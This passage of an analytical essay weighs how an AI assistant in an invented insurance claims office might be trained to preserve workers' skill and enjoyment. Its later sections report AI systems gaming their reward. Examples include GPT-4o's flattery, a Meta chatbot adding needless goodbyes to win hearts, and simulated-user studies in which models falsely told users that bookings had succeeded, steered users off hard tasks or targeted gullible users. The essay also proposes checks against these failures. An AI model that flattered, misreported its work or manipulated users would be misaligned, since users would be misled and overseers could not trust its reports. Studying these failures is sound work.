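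The model has to predict changes within a person. Suppose enjoyment varies as much as in the experience-sampling example, by 0.7 points between assessors and by 1 point within each assessor, here from day to day. A model that always predicted each assessor's average would still have a correlation of 0.57 with the daily ratings, but it would be useless as a reward because it would predict the same enjoyment whatever the assistant did.

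The model also has to predict how the assistant's help affects enjoyment. Assessors may enjoy days when they close many claims because the claims on those days are easy. A model trained on such data could predict that working faster increases enjoyment, and an assistant rewarded on those predictions would then hurry people through difficult claims. To check for this, the office could randomise whether each assessor gets answers or explanations on a given day, then compare the predicted difference in enjoyment with the reported one. If 100 assessors rated 20 days of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the reported difference would be about 0.06 points, assuming that the difference is the same for everyone. If assessors rated days with answers 0.3 points higher and the model predicted a difference of 0.8, its predictions would be a bad reward even if they matched the ratings well overall.

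Assigning credit would also be harder than it is for YouTube, where a viewer's rating of a video applies to one recommendation. An assessor's rating of a day covers 41 requests and everything else that happened, so the office would need to collect some ratings straight after individual claims.

Finally, the ratings have to be honest. YouTube viewers have little reason to inflate their ratings, but assessors who suspect that a manager will read theirs may give polite answers, and the model will then learn to predict those answers instead of the assessors' real opinions.

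### When the work is also due

Most of this evidence comes from teaching, where learning is the purpose. A wrong answer to a practice problem harms nobody, and an extra hour spent on Python is arguably good for the student. In a claims office, a family may be waiting for money, and a worker who spends an hour in useful struggle with one claim has less time to decide others. If the adaptive sequence in Taipei worked because students spent more time, an employer using it would have to pay workers for that extra time.

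The methods also depend on conditions that are rare at work. The Taipei software could pick from 40 problems per module, each with an automatic check. An office can't choose which claims arrive. It can send the hard ones to the assessors who would learn most from them, but somebody still has to do the easy ones. Assessors can't resubmit a decision until it is right, so there would be no meaningful attempts to count. The chess reward relied on an engine that could judge any move, while an office may wait months to learn whether it should have paid a claim.

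Chung and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to retraining workers, which seems the most natural place to start. A new assessor could spend a month training on old claims with known rulings, chosen by a learner model, before deciding live claims. The office could measure the effect with the same unassisted test it uses for everyone else. For live claims, the office would need a reward that also depends on whether the current decision is right.

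## Weighing accuracy, skill and enjoyment

Buçinca and colleagues' reward was a weighted sum, in which the weight *w* determined how much accuracy was worth giving up for later skill. In the invented claims office, explanations cost 6 points of accuracy at work compared with answers (78% against 84%) and gain 10 points on the later test without AI (68% against 58%). Explanations therefore have the higher total when

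10*w* > 6(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.375

At *w* = 0.375, one point on the test counts as much as 0.6 of a point of accuracy at work. A manager will probably find this ratio easier to defend than the weight alone, because it refers to things the office can measure.

### Units

Developers often divide each measure by its spread before adding the results, so that a measure that varies widely doesn't dominate the total. Suppose the spread is 5 points for accuracy at work and 15 for the test. The loss of 6 points becomes 1.2 and the gain of 10 becomes 0.67, so explanations score higher only if *w* exceeds about 0.64. An office that weights the two equally would choose explanations before this conversion and answers after it, even though its priorities hadn't changed.

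*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) gives the general rule that dividing each objective by its spread *s* turns a weight *w* into one proportional to *w*/*s*. In the office, equal weights become 0.5/5 for accuracy and 0.5/15 for skill, so skill gets a quarter of the reward instead of half. The spreads also depend on the current policy, so the effective weights can change during training. If the spread of test scores fell from 15 points to 10, skill's share would rise from 25% to 33% even though the chosen weights were still equal.

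Rescaling only the total of the weighted objectives avoids this problem, but the office still has to choose the original units. Combining objectives was easier in Buçinca and colleagues' policy, which gave equal weight to two answers that were each either right or wrong.

### Floors

The office could instead set a minimum requirement, such as "no loss of unassisted skill", and pick the most accurate option that meets it. If "no loss" means scoring at least as well as the group without AI (64%), answers don't meet the requirement and the office would choose explanations, however much it cares about accuracy.

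A floor and a weighted sum can also lead to different choices. Suppose the office tries delayed answers, where the AI shows its answer only after an assessor enters a provisional decision, and gets 80% accuracy at work and 64% on the later test. No weight would make a weighted sum select this option, because it beats answers only if *w* is above 0.4 and beats explanations only if *w* is below 0.33. Yet it meets the floor and is more accurate than explanations. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, notes this weakness of weighted sums and tests alternatives.

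One alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. The office's ideal would be 84% at work and 68% on the test, the best result on each measure. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 points for answers, 6 for explanations and 4 for delayed answers, so delayed answers rank first.

| Rule | Choice among no AI, answers and explanations | Choice with delayed answers added |
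| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, in points | Explanations | Explanations |
| Equal weights, divided by spread | Answers | Answers |
| Most accurate with at least 64% on the test | Explanations | Delayed answers |
| Smallest worst shortfall, equal weights | Explanations | Delayed answers |

Setting a floor also means deciding how much proof to require. The estimated skilling effect of explanations was +4 points, with a range of −0.1 to +8.1. Because that range extends just below zero, an office that required proof of no loss would reject explanations and go back to working without AI, at 62% accuracy. If it tolerated a loss of 1 point, explanations would pass. Delayed answers, with an estimated effect of zero and a similar margin of error, would pass only if the office tolerated a loss of about 4 points.

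Developers can train software with a floor on skill by raising the weight on skill whenever scores fall below the floor. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this weight can grow large enough to destabilise training, and proposes scaling the weights so that they always add up to 1. The method needs frequent feedback, but an office that tests skill every 12 weeks could adjust the weight only about four times a year.

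### Adding enjoyment

Assessors rated their enjoyment at 3.9 with answers and 3.6 with explanations on a 1-to-5 scale, which convert to 72.5 and 65 on a 0–100 scale. When accuracy, skill and enjoyment are weighted equally, the 10-point gain in skill from explanations no longer makes up for the loss of 6 points in accuracy and 7.5 in enjoyment, so answers score higher overall. If the office forgot to convert the scale, the enjoyment gap would count as only 0.3 points and explanations would score higher.

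If enjoyment gets more than about 21% of the weight, and accuracy and skill split the rest equally, the choice switches to answers. A fairly small weight on enjoyment can therefore reverse a decision to invest in skill. The right weight depends partly on whether well-being means pleasure or functioning well.

But skill and enjoyment needn't conflict. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess students 12 weeks of training with AI. Everyone received automatic tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help at any time. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing it made training feel less rewarding. Training without the button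 therefore seems to have been more satisfying as well as more effective, although the article gives no enjoyment scores.

People also don't always choose the help they rate well. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students liked an AI-supported worked example, particularly its usability, but mostly picked the ordinary version when they had a choice. The AI version had no clear learning advantage. An office that inferred enjoyment from assessors' choices could use the wrong value for enjoyment in its reward.

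### Who sets the weights

Employers usually decide how staff use AI, and their interests differ from their workers'. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who knows that AI use erodes skill and chooses how much of it to allow. In a simple version, where the AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally, the best share of AI use for the decision-maker is

*u* = ½[α − κ/(κ + δ)]

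Here α is the AI's own contribution, κ is how fast people gain and lose skill, and δ is how steeply the decision-maker discounts the future. The worker's skill eventually settles at a fraction 1 − *u* of its potential. With α = 1 and κ = 0.3, a patient decision-maker (δ = 0.1) uses AI for about 13% of the work, and an impatient one (δ = 0.5) for 31%. In the long run, the worker produces about 2% less than without AI under the patient decision-maker and 10% less under the impatient one.

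A worker who chose this path might still be content, because the early gains could outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases that leave the worker worse off overall, which can happen when a manager has a shorter time horizon or ignores what skill is worth to the worker elsewhere. Their model shows that a manager can harm workers even while understanding the effects of the decision, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

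Managers may also overlook lost capability because, as *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out, their accounts show only the savings on wages. Work done with AI can mislead them about people's skill too. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the AI phase to predict how they would later perform alone. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't.

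Employers have reasons to preserve skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models two of them, having someone to take over when the AI fails and attracting staff who want to learn. It also cites Gary Becker's argument that a competitive firm won't pay for skills that workers can take to another employer, so trainees pay for them through lower wages. If an assessor's skills are portable, the assessor may value them more than the claims office does.

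Developers influence the choice through defaults, and Liu and colleagues urge them to optimise for long-term capability and autonomy. Claimants have no say, though wrong decisions harm them. The public also has a stake. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that senior experts get so much from AI partly because they developed their judgment without it, and that the supply of such experts is now at risk.

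No single group should set every weight. The office could set a minimum accuracy on claimants' behalf, say 80%, and let assessors choose among the kinds of help that meet it. If the office also applied the 64% minimum for skill, only delayed answers would meet both. Without that option, the office would have to lower one minimum or design another kind of help that meets both.

### A mode for long-term well-being

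Anderson and colleagues argue that language model providers should offer at least one opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. They organise its design around three tensions.

| Tension | Question | What it could mean in a claims office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When | Does the system aim at immediate or long-term outcomes? | Closing today's claims, or being able to judge next year's |
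| Who | Does it serve the individual or a wider group? | The assessor, or also colleagues and claimants |
| How | How far should it guide the user's choices? | Answering on request, or first asking for the assessor's view |

For the third tension, they propose letting users pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks with the user, and a coach challenges the user. The weights on different objectives would change with the role. In the claims office, a concierge might use *w* = 0.1 and give answers, while a coach might use *w* = 0.7 and give explanations. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, and the user should be able to overrule it.

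Anderson and colleagues limit the proposal to personal advice and consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and many other productivity tasks. The exemption for coding seems too broad because it includes people who are still learning, and Shen and Tamkin found lower quiz scores among developers who had AI.

The roles and explanations carry over to work fairly well, but the opt-in is harder to transfer. Someone seeking advice about a friendship can choose a coach and accept the consequences, but an assessor who does so may miss a quota or delay a payment. A coach mode at work would need time set aside for it, or hardly anyone could choose it.

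### Workers who prefer ease

Some people would rather make their work easier than learn from it, and it isn't obvious that an assistant should overrule them. But requests for help are poor evidence of what people want overall. The chess students asked for help about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that they knew this was bad for their learning, and that the gap in skill remained weeks after training ended. However, these students had joined to improve at chess, while most assessors work to earn a living and may care less about learning.

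People can also appear to prefer using AI when they are under pressure to use it. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil for *Verification-Conditioned Use*. Three of them had deadlines that already assumed they would use AI. Nearly all said AI creates dependence in general, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves.

The office could ask assessors to choose in advance, for example picking Monday's mode on Friday. They would still use their own judgment, but they wouldn't have to decide while handling a difficult claim at 4 p.m. The office could also ask them what they value about the job. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) suggests asking workers which parts of their work are meaningful and which skills might fade.

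### Paternalism and harm to clients

Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma" (*AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026). Withholding an answer from an adult who has asked for it can be paternalistic, even if the adult later benefits. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode, know its purpose and be able to leave it, although they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

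Some people welcome limits on AI help. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides how people ask for AI help while solving problems. It reports a large improvement in retention (1.1 standard deviations), and several participants said they valued not getting the whole solution. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a milder limit, either a 30-second delay or a cap on requests, but the chess trial tested neither because it only compared having the button with not having it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people who got feedback about their own thinking handed less of it to an assistant, so restricting answers may be unnecessary.

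None of this settles the objection that clients haven't agreed to accept more errors so that someone else can learn. Choosing explanations over answers would mean 60 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of the same problem. An algorithm chooses which of three tests a doctor sees, and the doctor greatly overrates the most informative one. At first, the doctor's expected error is 0.0925 with only the two more familiar tests and 0.2525 with all three. But if the doctor learns from a single use, the error from the second patient onwards is zero with all three tests and 0.09 with the familiar two.

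Teaching the doctor gives the lower total error once there are at least three patients. But the first patient gets a worse prediction than one made with no tests, which has an error of 0.14. Noti and colleagues suggest favouring immediate performance in emergencies and learning when time is less pressing. An office could follow this by using closed claims for practice, or by having a colleague check live ones before a decision goes out. If it used explanations for only a tenth of claims, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points instead of 6, but the office would have to test whether that was enough practice to preserve skill.

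### Whether a replaced skill is worth keeping

If the AI is nearly always available, the office may not need assessors who can work without it. Suppose the AI is off for a share *f* of claims. Overall accuracy is then (1 − *f*) times accuracy with the AI plus *f* times accuracy without it, which is the earlier weighted sum with *w* = *f*. If the only reason for explanations is to prepare assessors for outages, they are worth using only when the AI is off for more than 37.5% of claims. If it is off for 2%, mistakes on those claims would have to matter about 29 times as much as ordinary ones to justify explanations. The reasons for keeping solo skill in this office must therefore be mostly unrelated to outages.

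Margondai and colleagues strengthen the objection. They note that a person with AI is often more capable than before, and that meta-analyses of earlier technologies mostly count against fears of lost skill. They also cite research on aviation, where automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. So we have to ask the question about each skill separately. An assessor may be able to forget the depreciation tables safely, but still needs to recognise when a repair bill makes no sense.

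The most important reason to keep some of the skills that AI replaces is to check its work. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers increasingly want junior developers who can judge code, but people have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it. Nobody has shown how much code people need to write to learn this, and practice at finding errors might teach judgment more directly. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more optimistic. It suggests that people could exchange technical skills for better judgment, but raises the concern that they may always delegate the same narrow skill first. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters expected AI to bring new skills, while some junior recruiters feared they couldn't do parts of their job without it.

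Another reason is that lost skill is hard to recover. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that a period of cheap AI can leave a population dependent on it even after the price rises again. An office that isn't sure which skills it will need could keep some assessors in regular practice, which would cost less than training everyone.

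### Novices and experts

Suppose half the assessors in the claims office are novices and half are experienced. Explanations lower novices' accuracy by 10 points and raise their test scores by 4. For experienced assessors, the changes are 2 and 16. The average loss in accuracy is still 6 points and the average gain on the test is still 10. But explanations are the better choice for novices only if *w* is above 0.71, and for experienced assessors only if it is above 0.11. With equal weights, the office should give novices answers and experienced assessors explanations.

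That would maximise the total while the people with the most to learn fell behind. Caosun and Aral's model can produce an extreme case in which experienced workers reach their full potential and novices lose all their skill. Singh and colleagues find that an employer's incentives can favour either group. If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most room to become a useful fallback. If workers can leave, the firm may favour the most skilled of those the AI still outperforms, because they are the most attracted by the chance to learn.

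The office also cannot assume that experts will manage their own AI use well. In the chess trial, strong players overused the button, just as beginners did. Having the button reduced learning less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar students without it.

There is a good case for giving a novice with 30 years of work ahead a higher *w* than a colleague about to retire. The office could also set a skill floor for novices, but it can't fairly enforce one on each person with a 20-case test, because one assessor's score has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points. For a comparison of 50 novices with AI and 50 without, the margin is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a large loss of skill but not a small one.

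## Checking that the measure survives optimisation

The office has to check that its measures still track skill and enjoyment after it trains an assistant on them, whatever weights it chooses. A test score can rise because an assessor knows more or because the test cases look familiar. Before training, most differences in score reflect knowledge, since nobody has tried to make the cases familiar. Training reinforces whatever the assistant does that raises the score, and making the cases familiar may be easier than teaching the assessor.

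Suppose an assistant chooses how an assessor spends ten hours of practice. An hour on varied claims adds 1 point of skill and therefore 1 point on the test. An hour on claims that closely resemble the test adds 3 points to the score but no skill. If the assistant is trained with the test score as its reward, it learns to assign all ten hours to the claims that resemble the test. The score then rises by 30 points instead of 10, but skill doesn't rise.

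Adak and colleagues call this "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart. Their survey suggests that developers of AI tutors would often miss it. Of the 88 studies they coded, only ten directly measured what people learned, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others never claimed to improve learning, but a developer who used their measures as rewards would have little idea whether learners benefited.

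### Teaching to the test

The ten hours of practice above are an example of teaching to the test. This is visible when the score rises on the training tests but not on new claims written by someone who hasn't seen the assistant's practice material.

The experiments with skill rewards couldn't have shown this failure, because Buçinca and colleagues' policy didn't choose the practice questions and the Taipei software's reward wasn't a test score. The closest evidence is the tutor that learned to give simulated students more of the answers.

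Adak and colleagues distinguish tutors that give away answers because training rewards helpfulness from those that do so because a learner presses them. An office that rewards quiz scores should test for both, since assessors with a quota have a good reason to press the tutor for answers.

### Making the work trivial

An assistant rewarded for assessors' enjoyment could fill in every decision and leave them only to click "approve". They might enjoy the break, at least for a while.

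Enjoyment that rises while interest falls is a sign that the measure is failing under optimisation. Lower mental demand alone isn't a failure, because an assistant that removed tedious forms would lower it too. The office could also add a few wrong recommendations to practice claims and check whether assessors still catch them.

The case for this failure is an argument about incentives, which Buçinca and colleagues couldn't test without enjoyment in the reward.

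### Flattery

An assistant can also earn high ratings by telling people they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

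Before launch, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users tracked thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so it partly repeated the measure OpenAI had just started to reward. Flattery that raised the reward would probably raise the trial's results too. An office that trains an assistant on satisfaction and then checks it with a satisfaction survey would make the same mistake.

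OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from the account how much of the flattery came from user ratings. A few days earlier, OpenAI said in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change might reduce flattery, but it wouldn't protect skill.

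*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) shows why flattery raises ratings. In three experiments, 2,405 people considered a personal conflict and received replies that either endorsed their side or disapproved of it. People rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and, in the two experiments that focused on AI replies, were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. The endorsing replies also made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, and endorsement reduced their willingness to make amends by 10%.

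Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so asking people whether an assistant flatters them is not a reliable check. But the experiments had no neutral replies, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. The "dependence" in the title was measured by people's stated intention to return, not by what they later did. The experiments also dealt with personal advice, where no senior assessor can rule on who was right.

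Cheng and colleagues' method for detecting flattery would work well in an office. They gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The office could give its assistant 100 claims with wrong provisional decisions and count how many of those decisions it endorses. If that number rises along with assessors' ratings, the assistant is probably flattering them.

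### Influencing how people answer

A system can also raise its ratings by changing when or how people give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Meta's chatbot. Users could respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to a reward for helpfulness and safety.

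The measure looked good beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts people gave. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active the following week. Han and colleagues then trained versions with different weights on hearts and randomly assigned users to them.

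| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't tried to leave. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a serious fault in an assistant meant to make people think.

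However, the goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, so per 100,000 replies, the aggressive version got roughly 28 more hearts and produced about 2,080 more replies with "bye". If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes account for only about 2 of those 28 hearts. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Removing the goodbyes would therefore remove the obvious symptom but leave most of the change in place.

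It is unclear whether the cheerful tone was bad for users. The helpfulness score came from another model trained on annotators' preferences, so its 16% fall may indicate harm but doesn't measure it directly. Han and colleagues prefer the moderate version, whose gain in hearts was much less certain (a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%). They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which is similar to the floor on skill that an office might set.

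An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found more serious behaviour with simulated users. A small language model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. After training on these ratings, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded.

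An office assistant could similarly tell an assessor that a claim was complete and get a good rating before anyone noticed the missing documents. This would show up as high ratings at the time and lower ones later. To check for it, the office should have somebody else collect some ratings at random times that the assistant can't predict.

### Steering hard cases away

Williams and colleagues' model also learned to discourage people from booking at all. After the booking tool had failed, the model might ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A user who gives up the trip never learns that the booking failed.

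An assistant rewarded for assessors' accuracy could do something similar by advising weaker assessors to pass on difficult claims. Suppose an assessor gets 80% of easy claims and 40% of hard ones right. With equal numbers of each, the overall score is 60%. If the assistant persuades the assessor to pass on half of the hard claims, the score on the remaining claims rises to 67% without any learning. The assessor also gets half as much practice on hard claims.

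Referring a claim to an experienced colleague can be the right choice, particularly for the claimant, so more referrals don't prove that something is wrong. The sign of a problem is that overall accuracy rises while accuracy stays the same on both easy and hard claims. The office can check by randomly choosing some practice claims that assessors must decide themselves, whatever the assistant suggests. Williams and colleagues' result comes from simulated bookings, and extending it to a skill reward is an argument by analogy.

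### Losing unhappy users

People who stop using an assistant also stop rating it, so training on ratings can reward a model for driving unhappy users away. Suppose the 20 unhappy assessors in the answers group were still using the AI, making the average rating 3.9. If a new version lowered every rating by 0.1 and drove those 20 away, the other 80 would average 4.0, and the reward would rise although nobody was happier.

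A system trained on enjoyment might drive unhappy people away. The sign would be a rising average from a shrinking number of people. This worry is reasonable, but it needs a direct test.

Ratings can also come from an unusual minority from the start. Only one reply in a thousand received a heart, so Meta's reward reflected little of what people who rarely react prefer. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the trained versions gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A similar reward at work might train an assistant to please the few assessors who like to chat.

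### Exploiting a simulated learner

A tutor trained on simulated learners can improve its score by giving help that works only on them. Adak and colleagues list several ways a simulation can make a tutor look better than it is. The simulated student may pretend to be confused, reveal knowledge that the real student lacks, or learn at an unrealistic speed. The student and the judge may also share biases, so that the judge rewards whatever the student responds to.

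A gain that disappears with real people, as it did for the Dutch tutoring system, is the sign that a system has exploited its measure. The chess tutors provide weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues trained a tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student, and players rated it below the untrained tutor on accuracy and personalisation. But the accuracy gap is only about three of the 74 ratings, and the tutor may have become less personal because its training didn't reward teaching style, rather than because it exploited the measure.

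Testing a tutor on a second simulator, built from different data, would be an easy way to catch some shortcuts. But both simulators can be inaccurate for the students who most need support, because data on them are often the scarcest, as Radmehr and colleagues note. A test with real people therefore has to include those students.

### A checking procedure

An office can look for all seven failures with one routine, which it should set up before training starts.

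1. Write down the outcome, the test, the groups to compare and the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise it will be tempting to report whichever measure happened to improve.
2. Keep a test that never enters training. People who don't work on the assistant should write it, using claims the assistant has never handled, and the developers shouldn't see the cases.
3. Test again after a delay, such as a month. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session tests miss harms that build up through many small nudges.
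4. After each round of training, compare the reward with the score on the held-out test. The comparison should be between versions of the assistant, because within one version able assessors will usually do well on both measures, even if the new version has made everyone worse.
5. Report the results separately for novices, experienced assessors and any other groups named at the start.
6. Keep a randomly assigned group without AI, and include everyone originally assigned to each group.
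7. Decide in advance what result would stop the training.

Reporting by subgroup matters because a trained system can treat people differently. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions that hinted they were gullible, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual. Because the researchers designed some users to reward harm, the experiment shows that such targeting is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

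Two per cent of 100 assessors is two people. If each lost 30 points of skill, the group's average would fall by only 0.6 points, and comparing novices with experienced staff would not reveal the loss either. Somebody should therefore also read a sample of conversations, including those of the assessors whose scores fell most. Automatic filtering is a poor substitute, because when Williams and colleagues used other language models to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model sometimes became manipulative in subtler ways.

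### Four invented rounds

Suppose the insurer that owns the office trains an assistant in four rounds, using scores on the assistant's own practice quizzes as the reward. The insurer gives each version to a new random group of 100 assessors across its branches for 12 weeks, while a new group of 100 works without AI. Half of each group are novices. Everyone then takes a held-out test of 20 claims without AI, and another a month later.

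| Round | Reward (quiz score) | Held-out test, with prior AI use | Held-out test, no AI | Skilling effect | Effect a month later | Effect for novices | Effect for experienced staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 66% | 64% | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 64% | +6 | +5 | +4 | +8 |
| 3 | 81% | 68% | 65% | +3 | +1 | −2 | +8 |
| 4 | 88% | 63% | 64% | −1 | −4 | −8 | +6 |

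The reward rises in every round, so a developer who looked only at quiz scores would release version 4. The held-out score peaks in round 2 and then falls. By round 4, the average effect is close to zero, but novices who used the assistant score 8 points lower than novices without AI. The margin of error for a group of that size is about 6 points, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be because the assistant has started drilling people on its own quizzes, which does little harm to experienced staff, who already know the basics.

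### When to stop

Stopping at the first fall would be too cautious. Each skilling effect in the table has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin on the difference between two rounds is nearly 6, so the fall of 3 points between rounds 2 and 3 could easily be luck. If the true effect never changed, the estimate would fall from one round to the next half the time, but it would fall twice in a row only one time in six.

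The insurer could therefore decide to stop training after two consecutive falls in the skilling effect while the reward is rising, or as soon as any named group has a loss larger than its margin of error. In this example, round 4 meets both conditions. A rule that sometimes stops too early is acceptable because a false alarm wastes some training time, whereas missing a real loss of skill could leave hundreds of novices less able to do their job.

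The rule should also let people act on concerns that nobody has yet quantified. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when user trials look good. At the insurer, a senior assessor who noticed that novices had stopped asking questions could pause the training before the next test.

Version 2 is the obvious one to keep, but its true effect is probably smaller than +6, because +6 is the highest of four noisy estimates. If all four versions had the same true effect, the highest estimate would exceed it by about 2 points on average. Each time the insurer uses the held-out test to choose a version, it also favours versions that happen to suit those test cases. The insurer should test version 2 once more, with new people and new claims, before giving it to everyone.

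This example needs 800 assessors and almost a year, not counting the final test. An office with 300 assessors can't repeat it, but could compare one finished version of the AI with working without AI, and reject that version if skill falls. The office would then know whether that version was safe to use, but not whether an earlier one would have taught people more.
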